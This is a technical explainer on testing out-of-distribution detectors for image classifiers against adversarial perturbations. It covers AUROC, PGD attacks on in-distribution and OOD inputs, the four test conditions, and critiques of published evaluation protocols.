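# Testing out-of-distribution detectors against attacks on in-distribution inputs, out-of-distribution inputs, or both

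## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how can it be attacked?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a part of a machine learning system that flags inputs unlike the system's training data. A classifier trained to recognise animals will label any image as some animal, even a photograph of a bus. The detector lets the system reject the bus photograph, warn an operator or fall back on a more cautious rule. Small deliberate changes to an image, often imperceptible to people, can make the detector flag an in-distribution input (one that resembles the training data) or miss an OOD one. Researchers measure this weakness by attacking the in-distribution test inputs, the OOD ones, or both, and comparing the detector's performance in each case with its performance on unaltered inputs.

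Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird, horse and truck. For a neural network trained to classify these photographs, a new picture of a horse is an in-distribution (ID) input because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. A handwritten four from MNIST, a collection of scanned digits, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. It comes from a different distribution, and none of the ten classes is right for it. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses the same example to illustrate the problem.

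Whether an image is OOD depends on its content, so poor quality alone does not make it OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry photo of a dog is still ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. Their benchmark also grades OOD data by difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 photographs are "near-OOD" because they also show everyday objects, but from other classes. MNIST digits are "far-OOD" because they differ from the training photographs in both meaning and low-level appearance, and they are usually easier to detect.

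### The score and the threshold

A detector reduces each input $x$ to a single number, the OOD score $g(x)$. In this report, a higher score always means more OOD. A deployed detector also needs a threshold $\tau$, and it flags the input when $g(x) > \tau$. Some papers, such as *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), instead give high scores to ID inputs and flag the low ones. Multiplying the score by −1 converts one convention into the other.

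The score has three common sources. The simplest is the classifier's confidence. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest of these probabilities. Its negative serves as an OOD score, so a "horse" prediction with 97% confidence scores −0.97 and a "truck" prediction with 40% confidence scores −0.40, which is higher. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, is another score based on confidence.

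Distance scores use the network's features, the numbers it computes for an image just before the final layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest distribution. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, scales distance by the distribution's spread in each direction.

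A discriminator is a network trained only to tell ID inputs from OOD inputs, and its output is the score. ATD, the detector introduced in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022), uses a discriminator. Confidence and distance scores, by contrast, can come from an existing classifier without retraining, and researchers call detectors that work this way post-hoc.

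### Measuring a detector without choosing a threshold

In an invented example, three CIFAR-10 photographs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three handwritten digits score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 flags all three digits but also wrongly flags the photograph at 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 flags no photographs but misses the digit at 0.4. No threshold gets all six right, and the choice between these two depends on which error is worse.

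AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold slides from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. For $m$ ID scores $a_i$ and $n$ OOD scores $b_j$,

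$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[b_j > a_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[b_j = a_i]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The six scores make nine pairs:

| | Photograph at 0.1 | Photograph at 0.3 | Photograph at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit at 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit at 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

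Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 88.9%. If the last photograph scored 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would tie with the lowest digit, and the AUROC would be 8.5/9, or 94.4%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and one whose scores carry no information gets 50%.

This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so softmax confidence can work as an OOD score even when it is misleading as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, it predicted a digit with 91% confidence on average. But its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so the noise scored as more OOD in about 90% of noise-digit pairs.

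Many papers also report FPR95, which has two definitions. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) define it as the percentage of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines it as the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The two numbers generally differ for the same detector. AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD is treated as the positive class, because swapping their roles and reversing the scores doesn't change which ID-OOD pairs are ranked correctly.

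### Small changes and how to find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network produce a wrong output. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, limits the size of the change. For CIFAR images, the budget is usually 8/255, which means the attacker may change each of the image's 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The subject of the image is still recognisable after a change this small.

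Within this budget the attacker wants the most damaging change, and there are far too many candidates to try one by one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack, searches by repeated small steps. Let $L$ be whatever quantity the attacker wants to raise. One step is

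$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase $L$. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, moving each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $L$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the budget around the original image back within it. The attack repeats these steps from the resulting image. To compute the gradients, the attacker needs access to the network's internals or to a similar enough substitute network.

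Lyons Keenan and colleagues test detectors with attacks that take 40 steps of 0.5/255. Without the projection, a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 20 levels. With it, a value that rises steadily from 120 reaches 128 after 16 steps and stays there for the other 24. The extra steps are useful when the best direction for a pixel value changes as the rest of the image changes.

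PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar values of $L$. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. Their $L$ was a classifier's error, so the finding may not hold for every OOD score.

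Two training methods are common among the detectors that researchers attack. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked copies of its training images, usually made with PGD during training, so that it learns to classify images correctly even under the worst change the attack can find. Outlier exposure adds a set of outliers to the training data so that the model learns to treat them as OOD, for example by spreading its probability evenly over the classes.

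### Attacking the label or attacking the score

The same algorithm can carry out different attacks, depending on the choice of $L$. In the usual attack on a classifier, $L$ is the classifier's error on the true label, and the attack succeeds if the classifier labels the horse a deer. An attack on a detector instead targets the OOD score, and the predicted label may stay correct.

Fooling the classifier does not imply fooling the detector, or vice versa. A label attack may well make the classifier confidently predict "deer", and a confidence-based detector treats high confidence as a sign of an ID input, so the score barely changes. The usual label attack cannot be applied to OOD inputs such as a handwritten four, because they have no true label among the ten classes.

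Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the difference on OSAD, an earlier defence whose original evaluation had attacked only the classifier. Under a label attack, OSAD's classification accuracy was 41.9% and its detection AUROC was 81.3%. Under an attack on the detection score, accuracy was 77.7% but AUROC was only 54.4%, close to guessing. Testing with the label attack alone would have made the detector seem fairly robust.

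Label attacks are still used to test detectors. *TriScore* (2026) presents a post-hoc detector and averages its main adversarial results over ten attacks on the classifier. It reports adaptive attacks, which are designed against the full detector under test, only in an appendix. Its main-table AUROC of 72.04% on one network, RegNet, therefore gives little indication of how the detector would perform against an attacker trying to change its score.

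### Two directions and four test conditions

A detector can make two kinds of error, and there is an attack for each. An ID-to-OOD attack takes an ID input $x$, such as the horse, and looks for a change $\delta$ within the budget such that $g(x+\delta) > \tau$, so the detector wrongly flags it as OOD. An OOD-to-ID attack takes an OOD input, such as the handwritten four, and looks for a change such that $g(x+\delta) \le \tau$, so the detector accepts it as ID. AUROC doesn't use a fixed threshold, so when a test measures AUROC, the attacker raises the scores of ID inputs or lowers the scores of OOD inputs as far as the budget permits.

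Calling the first outcome a false alarm assumes that an attacked image of a horse still counts as ID, and not all papers assume this. Lee and colleagues wanted their detector to catch adversarial images as well as OOD ones. They reported as a success that it flagged 95.8% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by one strong label attack while accepting 95% of the normal ones. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that this approach treats attacked ID images as OOD and produces needless alarms.

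Whether a detector should flag the altered horse depends on the detector's job. A detector meant to catch tampering should flag it, but one meant to separate known content from unknown should treat it as known, since its content has not changed. Tests that attack ID and OOD inputs separately score detectors on the second job, so a detector that flags everything suspicious will do badly in them.

Attacking or sparing each side gives four test conditions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues label them "Clean", "In", "Out" and "In and Out". Lyons Keenan and colleagues write "Clean", "ID→OOD", "OOD→ID" and "Both" for the same four, in the order of this table:

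| Condition | ID test inputs | OOD test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | unchanged | unchanged |
| One-sided, ID attacked | changed to raise their scores | unchanged |
| One-sided, OOD attacked | unchanged | changed to lower their scores |
| Combined | changed to raise their scores | changed to lower their scores |

In the combined setting, each image still receives only one change, within the same budget as before. But AUROC compares the scores of pairs of images, and the attack now raises the horse's score and lowers the four's. Both groups therefore describe the budget as effectively doubled.

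## How are the four test conditions built?

A test of all four conditions needs only two runs of the attack. One run makes an altered copy of every ID test image, and the other makes an altered copy of every OOD test image. The detector then scores the originals and the copies. That gives four lists of scores, and each condition compares one ID list with one OOD list. In order, the researcher has to:

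1. choose an ID test set and one or more OOD test sets;
2. choose the OOD score;
3. write a loss that raises the score on ID images and lowers it on OOD images;
4. run PGD on that loss within the budget;
5. clip the result to valid pixel values;
6. score the originals and the attacked copies;
7. compute an AUROC for each pairing of an ID list with an OOD list.

### Choosing the images

The ID images are usually the test split of the dataset that the classifier trained on, which for CIFAR-10 means 10,000 photographs. The OOD images must fit the network's input and must not show the ID classes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, drew 1,000 images of each digit from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and took all 5,640 images of a texture collection. They shrank the textures to 32 by 32 pixels before the attack, so the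 attack budget covers the same 3,072 colour values as for a CIFAR photograph.

In-distribution and OOD classes can be hard to keep separate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues included a dataset of bird photographs among their OOD sets, although "bird" is a CIFAR-10 class. They defended it as a near-OOD case, but a detector that classifies a bird as in-distribution is arguably correct, and the test counts that as a miss. Without any attack, one of their baselines, a vision transformer with a distance score, reached an AUROC of 76.0% on the birds and at least 95.2% on each of the other seven sets.

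Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, also built tests from a single dataset. They randomly assigned 60% of its classes to be ID and the other 40% to be OOD, and averaged results over ten such splits. This guarantees that the classes differ while the style of photography stays the same.

When a detector is trained with outlier exposure, the auxiliary outliers must not reappear in the test. Chen and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

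### Turning the score into a loss

The most direct attack targets the detector's score, $g(x)$. Let $s = +1$ for an ID image and $s = -1$ for an OOD image. Mirzaei and Mathis run the usual PGD step with $L(x) = s\,g(x)$, which raises the score of an ID horse and lowers that of an OOD handwritten four. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) also describes attacks on detectors as following the score's gradient. The main adversarial results of *TriScore* come from attacks on the classifier, so they match none of the four conditions.

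Researchers often attack a function of the score, such as its logarithm. This makes no difference to PGD as long as the function always increases with the score. If $h$ is such a function, the chain rule gives $\nabla_x h(g(x)) = h'(g(x))\,\nabla_x g(x)$. Since $h'$ is positive, every component of the gradient keeps its sign, and PGD uses only the signs.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a loss for each of three types of detector, and Chen and colleagues give one for distance scores. In the table, $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and PGD raises the quantity shown.

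| Detector | OOD score | Raised on ID images | Raised on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | higher when the prediction is flatter | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$ | $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$ |
| Discriminator with output $D$, where 1 means ID | $1 - D$ | $-\log D$ | $-\log(1 - D)$ |
| Classifier with an extra class for OOD inputs | $p_{K+1}$ | $\log p_{K+1}$ | $-\log p_{K+1}$ |
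| Mahalanobis distances combined into a probability $q$ of being ID | $1 - q$ | $-\log q$ | $-\log(1 - q)$ |

For a discriminator, the two expressions are the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction, computed against the image's true label, in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The attacker raises this loss to push the output towards the wrong answer. ATD computes features with one network and feeds them to its discriminator, so the attacker has to follow the gradient back through both to the pixels. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call this an end-to-end attack.

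ATOM is the detector with the extra-class design. On CIFAR-10, its classifier has eleven outputs, ten for the ordinary classes and one for everything else, and the eleventh probability is its OOD score. The attack raises that probability on an in-distribution image, such as a horse, and lowers it on an out-of-distribution image, such as a handwritten four, regardless of which ordinary classes gain or lose probability.

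For softmax detectors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their attack as raising or lowering entropy, but the formula in their pseudocode is the average log-probability over the classes. Both measures peak when all classes are equally likely, so maximizing the average log-probability also flattens a prediction, but the two can rank other predictions differently.

Suppose that a ten-class network gives one class 91% and each of the other nine 1%. The entropy is 0.50 and the average log-probability is −4.15. If it instead gives two classes 49.96% each and the other eight 0.01% each, the entropy rises to 0.70, which makes the image look more OOD, but the average log-probability falls to −7.51, which makes it look more ID by the attack's measure. An attacker trying to hide an OOD image would prefer the first prediction, but this loss steers the attack toward the second. The rule about increasing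 functions therefore does not cover this loss, and the attack may be somewhat weaker than the strongest one. Chen and colleagues used the average log-probability only to flatten predictions on ID images, and lowered the entropy itself on OOD images.

A larger mismatch arises when the attack's loss and the detector's score use different parts of the network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also paired their own detector, HALO, with a relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. They still attacked it with the softmax loss, and warned that such an attack can overstate robustness. The attack cut the AUROC from 83.2% to 59.6% in the combined setting, so they saw no need for a better one. Its success did expose a weakness, but if it had failed, the detector might still have been easy to fool.

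### Running the attack

The following pseudocode covers the rest of the procedure. Here, `loss` is any quantity that rises with the OOD score. For a discriminator, $1 - D$ gives the same steps as the two logarithms in the table.

```
function attack(x, s):            # s = +1 for an ID image, -1 for an OOD image
    x_adv = x + random noise between -budget and +budget
    repeat N times:
        grad  = gradient of s * loss(x_adv) with respect to x_adv
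        x_adv = x_adv + step_size * sign(grad)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - budget, x + budget)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
    return x_adv

A  = scores of the ID images
B  = scores of the OOD images
A* = scores of attack(x, +1) for every ID image x
B* = scores of attack(x, -1) for every OOD image x

clean        = AUROC(A,  B)
ID attacked  = AUROC(A*, B)
OOD attacked = AUROC(A,  B*)
combined     = AUROC(A*, B*)
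```

The attack starts from a random point within the budget because the gradient at the original image can be uninformative and different starting points can lead to different results. A random restart repeats the attack from another random point and keeps the more damaging result.

The first clipping operation is the projection $\Pi$, which enforces the budget. The second keeps every colour value between 0 and 1, the range of a real image, and restricts the attack more on MNIST than on CIFAR. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, with value 0, and the attack can lighten a black pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 but cannot darken it. It can move a mid-grey pixel in a CIFAR photograph by up to 8 levels in either direction.

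Both limits are defined for images on a 0–1 scale, but many image pipelines use a different one. The OpenOOD benchmark normalises its images by subtracting the mean colour and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 on the normalised scale changes the actual image by only 2/255, so a test that doesn't correct for this would use a quarter of the stated budget. Lyons Keenan and colleagues convert the images back to the 0–1 scale, attack them there and normalise them again before scoring.

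The complete detector then scores the final attacked image as a new input. The attack's final loss cannot replace this score because the two are often different quantities. For example, HALO by default scores images with GEN, a generalised form of entropy that is more sensitive to small deviations in a prediction, while the attack on it uses the average log-probability.

### From four lists to four AUROCs

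The invented example with three photographs and three handwritten digits shows how the lists combine. Suppose the attack on the photographs raises their scores from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.35, 0.65 and 0.80, and the attack on the digits lowers their scores from 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.50 and 0.62.

| Condition | Photograph scores | Digit scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
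| Clean | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 8 of 9 | 88.9% |
| ID attacked | 0.35, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 6 of 9 | 66.7% |
| OOD attacked | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.62 | 5 of 9 | 55.6% |
| Combined | 0.35, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.62 | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |

The combined setting doesn't require attacking any image a second time. In the sum that defines AUROC, raising a photograph's score can only turn a correctly ordered pair into a tie or a wrongly ordered one, whatever the digits' scores are. The strongest attack on a photograph is therefore the one that raises its score the most, whether or not the digits are also attacked.

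This also reduces the computation needed to test on several OOD sets. With six OOD sets, the researcher attacks the ID images once and each OOD set once. Those seven runs produce 24 AUROCs, four for each OOD set. The computation is still considerable, since a 40-step attack on 10,000 images requires 400,000 gradient computations. Azizmalayeri and colleagues needed 2.75 hours to evaluate ATD on one consumer graphics card, compared with five hours to train it.

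Reusing the attacked copies is safe only if the detector scores each image independently. OpenGAN, a discriminator-based detector used as a baseline in the 2022 tests, does not, because its authors evaluate it in training mode, where an image's score depends partly on the other images in the batch. Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed the OpenGAN authors' guidelines for that baseline but evaluated ATD in test mode, which avoids this dependence.

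If a paper omits one of the four AUROCs, readers cannot calculate it from the others. In the 2022 results, one adversarially trained network using the Mahalanobis distance scored 42.9% with its ID images attacked and 52.7% with its OOD images attacked. With the relative version of that distance, it scored 43.6% and 52.3%. These one-sided figures differ by less than a point, but the AUROC with both sets attacked was 23.2% with one distance and 15.1% with the other. That combined AUROC depends on how the scores of the attacked ID images overlap with those of the attacked OOD images, which neither one-sided figure measures.

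### How the protocol developed

Before 2020, work on attacking OOD detectors dealt mainly with misses, so researchers attacked only the OOD images. Chen and colleagues argued that false alarms deserve the same attention, using the example of a car that rejects an altered stop sign as unfamiliar and so fails to stop. They defined a detector's robust error as the average of its worst-case error rates on the two sides, which in the notation used here is

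$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[g(x+\delta) > \tau] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{OOD}}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[g(x+\delta) \le \tau]\right),$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all changes within the budget. Because PGD may miss the worst change, it gives only a lower bound on this error.

Their experiments attacked both ID and OOD inputs and reported a single attacked AUROC next to the clean one. The attack used a small budget of 1/255, with ten steps of 1/255. Even so, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the plain softmax-confidence detector's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3%, averaged over six OOD sets. The AUROC of ALOE, the detector they trained on attacked ID images and attacked outliers, fell from 98.3% to 91.3%. In an appendix, they raised the budget to as much as 4/255, where ALOE's attacked AUROC was 75.5%.

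A single score under attack doesn't show whether a detector fails through false alarms, misses or both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in 2022. They also objected that earlier evaluations had used attack budgets too small to be a serious test, left the ID images unattacked or attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Their main results all used a budget of 8/255, and they displayed attacked images to show that these still looked the same.

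Under these conditions ALOE, scored by softmax confidence, had a clean AUROC of 84.3%. Its AUROC was 66.4% with the ID images attacked, 53.8% with the OOD images attacked and 28.7% with both attacked. Misses were therefore the larger problem, which can be seen only because the two attacks were also reported separately, unlike in the 2020 format. The fall from 91.3% to 28.7% can't be attributed to the larger budget alone, because the OOD sets and the training also changed.

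By 2025 the trouble was that each group had its own datasets and attack strengths. Lyons Keenan and colleagues kept the four conditions and the budget of 8/255, but took their ID and OOD pairings from OpenOOD. They also retrained the competing methods in a consistent setup. The two protocols compare as follows for CIFAR-10:

| | Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) | Lyons Keenan and colleagues (2025) |
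|---|---|---|
| OOD test sets | MNIST, TinyImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, Birds, Flowers, COIL-100 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| Auxiliary outliers | Food-101 | TIN597 |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps | 10 for the baselines, 100 for ATD | 40 for every method |
| Step size | 2/255 for the baselines, 0.2/255 for ATD | 0.5/255 |
| Random starts | one | one |
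| Main results | average over the eight OOD sets | separate figures for each OOD set |

Only three OOD sets appear in both columns, which alone makes comparing the averages directly risky. SVHN was a validation set in 2022, used to pick the best version of ATD's discriminator during training, but it was one of the test sets in 2025. The auxiliary outliers also differ. Food-101 contains only photographs of dishes, while TIN597 is an image set that OpenOOD provides for use as auxiliary outliers, with no overlap with the TinyImageNet test images.

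In all three cases, the step size is 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. Adding steps therefore makes each one smaller but leaves the total travel at 20 levels, as calculated earlier for the 40-step attack. The permitted range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at one edge can reach the other with 4 levels to spare.

In the 2022 study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the baselines with 10 steps and their own method, ATD, with 100. The extra steps put ATD at a disadvantage, because a finer search can find more damaging changes. When they checked how many steps were enough, two of the baselines, OSAD and an adversarially trained classifier called HAT, stopped losing AUROC after about 10 steps, and ATD after about 50. They did not report this check for the other baselines, and if 10 steps were too few for some of those, their published scores are too high.

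In 2025 results with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the OOD dataset, HALO scored 94.6% on clean images, 80.9% with the ID images attacked, 82.3% with the OOD images attacked, and 61.9% with both attacked.

Other researchers have kept parts of this format. Like Chen and colleagues, Mirzaei and Mathis report only the clean and the combined AUROC, but their attack search is far more thorough, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. They use perturbation limits of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for large ones. Li and colleagues also defend against attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, citing the 2022 results as the reason, but they don't use a large set of auxiliary outliers.

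Stoica and colleagues use the OpenOOD pairings, with 40 attack steps and budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Unlike Mirzaei and Mathis, they report each attack direction in its own column and leave out the combined setting. The columns are named "PGD-min" and "PGD-max", after whether the attack minimises or maximises a score that is high for ID inputs. Minimising the score makes an ID image look OOD, so PGD-min is the ID-to-OOD attack and PGD-max is the OOD-to-ID attack. A reader who assumes that a high score means OOD would swap the two columns and mistake a detector prone to misses for one prone to false alarms.

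## What does AUROC measure when one side or both sides are attacked?

AUROC compares the scores of ID-OOD pairs, and an attack changes those scores. The most an attacker can do to an ID input $x$ is find the highest score within the budget. For an OOD input $y$, it is the lowest:

$$g^{\uparrow}(x)=\max_{\delta}\, g(x+\delta), \qquad g^{\downarrow}(y)=\min_{\delta}\, g(y+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all changes that stay within the budget and leave a valid image. For a random ID input $X$ and a random OOD input $Y$, the four conditions measure four probabilities, with ties counting half:

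| Condition | AUROC with the strongest possible attack |
|---|---|
| Clean | $P[\,g(Y) > g(X)\,]$ |
| ID attacked | $P[\,g(Y) > g^{\uparrow}(X)\,]$ |
| OOD attacked | $P[\,g^{\downarrow}(Y) > g(X)\,]$ |
| Combined | $P[\,g^{\downarrow}(Y) > g^{\uparrow}(X)\,]$ |

The attacker picks the worst change for each input separately, and AUROC then averages over inputs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) rejects taking the worst case across all OOD samples instead. AUROC would then be close to zero if a single sample received high confidence.

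### The order of the four figures

With the strongest attacks, the combined AUROC can't exceed either one-sided AUROC, and neither of those can exceed the clean one. The proof is short. Leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget, so $g^{\uparrow}(x) \ge g(x)$ and $g^{\downarrow}(y) \le g(y)$. Each ID-OOD pair has a value of 1, ½ or 0 in the AUROC sum. Raising the ID score can't increase this value, and neither can lowering the OOD score. The step from clean to one-sided makes one of these moves, and the step from one-sided to combined makes the other. No pair gains value at either step, so the average can't rise:

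$$A_{\text{both}} \;\le\; \min(A_{\text{ID}}, A_{\text{OOD}}) \;\le\; \max(A_{\text{ID}}, A_{\text{OOD}}) \;\le\; A_{\text{clean}}.$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. It holds exactly on a finite test set, as long as all four AUROC figures use the same images and each image's score depends on that image alone. It also applies to attack budgets. A larger budget can't give a higher AUROC, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

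PGD may miss the most damaging change to an input, so the AUROC under PGD is an upper bound on the true worst-case AUROC. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares this with a "guaranteed" AUC, a lower bound that uses a proven limit on how far the score can move. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports both bounds for attacks on OOD images. For HALO, the upper bound levels off as the attack takes more steps. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured a combined AUROC of 63.06% with five steps, 61.81% with 40 and 61.75% with 120.

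If published figures break the order, the attack was too weak or the test was faulty. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a vision transformer with OpenMax, a score that estimates the probability of an unknown class. With the ID images attacked, its AUROC was 33.9% at 4/255 and 34.6% at 8/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so it should have lowered AUROC at least as much. The 10-step attack at 8/255 must have missed changes that the attack at 4/255 found.

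A smaller violation appears in the results for ROSS, the detector of Stoica and colleagues. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy, and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. At its highest noise setting, the AUROC was 58.84% on clean images and 58.87% with the ID images attacked at 2/255. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 levels out of 255, while the attack was limited to two levels. The attack also followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of the final ROSS score. The difference of 0.03 points has no practical importance and could come from the random noise alone, but it shows that this attack had no measurable effect.

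Researchers can prevent most violations by keeping, for each image, the most damaging version found so far, including the original. However, an attack that changes nothing also passes the check, because its four AUROCs are equal. All 42 combinations of method and OOD dataset in the main 2025 comparison respect the order, so gross errors are ruled out, but this doesn't show that the attacks were strong.

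*SG-OIF* (2025) gives the usual range of AUROC as 50% to 100%, but an attack can lower it to 0%. Without an attacker, a detector with an AUROC of 10% would be useful, because reversing its scores would give 90%. Reversal doesn't defend against an attack, because the attacker would target the reversed scores. It would also reduce a clean AUROC of 94.3% to 5.7%.

### One threshold or two

Suppose that every ID input scores 0, every OOD input scores 3, and an attack can move any score by 2. Attacking only the ID inputs raises their scores to 2, and attacking only the OOD inputs lowers theirs to 1. In both cases, every OOD input still scores higher than every ID input, so the AUROC stays at 100%. Attacking both sides gives the ID inputs a score of 2 and the OOD inputs a score of 1, so the AUROC falls to 0% because every OOD input now scores lower than every ID input.

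The two perfect results depend on different thresholds:

| Threshold | ID input, unattacked (0) | ID input, attacked (2) | OOD input, unattacked (3) | OOD input, attacked (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | accepted | false alarm | caught | caught |
| 1.5 | accepted | false alarm | caught | missed |
| 2.5 | accepted | accepted | caught | missed |

A threshold of 2.5 withstands the attack on ID inputs, and a threshold of 0.5 withstands the attack on OOD inputs, but no threshold withstands both. AUROC doesn't show this because it isn't computed at a fixed threshold. Under each one-sided figure, the defender can in effect choose a threshold after learning which side the attacker will target.

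If the OOD inputs scored 5 instead of 3, both one-sided AUROCs would still be 100%. The combined AUROC would rise to 100%, since the attacked scores would be 2 and 3, and a threshold of 2.5 would work under either attack. The one-sided AUROCs therefore don't distinguish this detector from the first, which fails completely against at least one of the attacks at any single threshold.

The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases. At a threshold $\tau$, let $F(\tau)$ be the share of ID inputs that an attacker can push above $\tau$, and let $C(\tau)$ be the share of OOD inputs that stay above $\tau$ despite an attack. Plotting $C$ against $F$ gives the ROC curve of the combined setting. Each point on the curve shows how well the detector resists both attacks at the same threshold. The robust error that Chen and colleagues defined in 2020 is the average of the two failure rates, $F(\tau)$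 and $1 - C(\tau)$, at one such point.

The combined AUROC is relevant whenever the defender has to fix a threshold before knowing which attack will come. $F$ and $C$ describe separate inputs, so the two attacks need not happen together, or even come from the same attacker. Azizmalayeri and colleagues include the combined setting to show how attacks shift the scores, but they consider one-sided evaluation "more reasonable in practice". Lyons Keenan and colleagues call the scenario in which both attacks happen "more speculative". Both groups treat the combined setting as a model of two simultaneous attacks.

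AUROC measured with one side attacked is the better guide when only that attack is plausible. Someone trying to get prohibited images past a filter wants the detector to miss them and gains nothing from false alarms, so the operator can lower the threshold to allow for that attack.

The combined setting also assumes that every input has been attacked. If an attacker reaches a random share $p$ of the ID inputs and a random share $q$ of the OOD inputs, each pair falls into one of the four conditions, and the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

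$$(1-p)(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p(1-q)\,A_{\text{ID}} + (1-p)q\,A_{\text{OOD}} + pq\,A_{\text{both}}.$$

ATD's four AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are 94.3%, 83.7%, 86.2% and 69.3%. With a tenth of each side attacked, the formula gives 92.4%. This is the detector's average performance on mixed traffic, and it is a poor measure of performance on the attacked inputs, which are usually the ones that matter for security.

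### Does attacking both sides double the budget?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues claim that the combined setting effectively doubles the budget. Lyons Keenan and colleagues repeat the claim and call the setting "strictly harder". The ordering proof shows that it is never easier, but it can be equally hard. In the 2025 results, a plain outlier-exposure detector already scored 0.00% with only the SVHN images attacked, so the combined attack could not lower the score further.

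Attacking both sides can double the change in the gap between two scores. In the 0–3 example, a one-sided attack reduces the gap by 2 and the combined attack reduces it by 4, the same as a one-sided attack with twice the effect.

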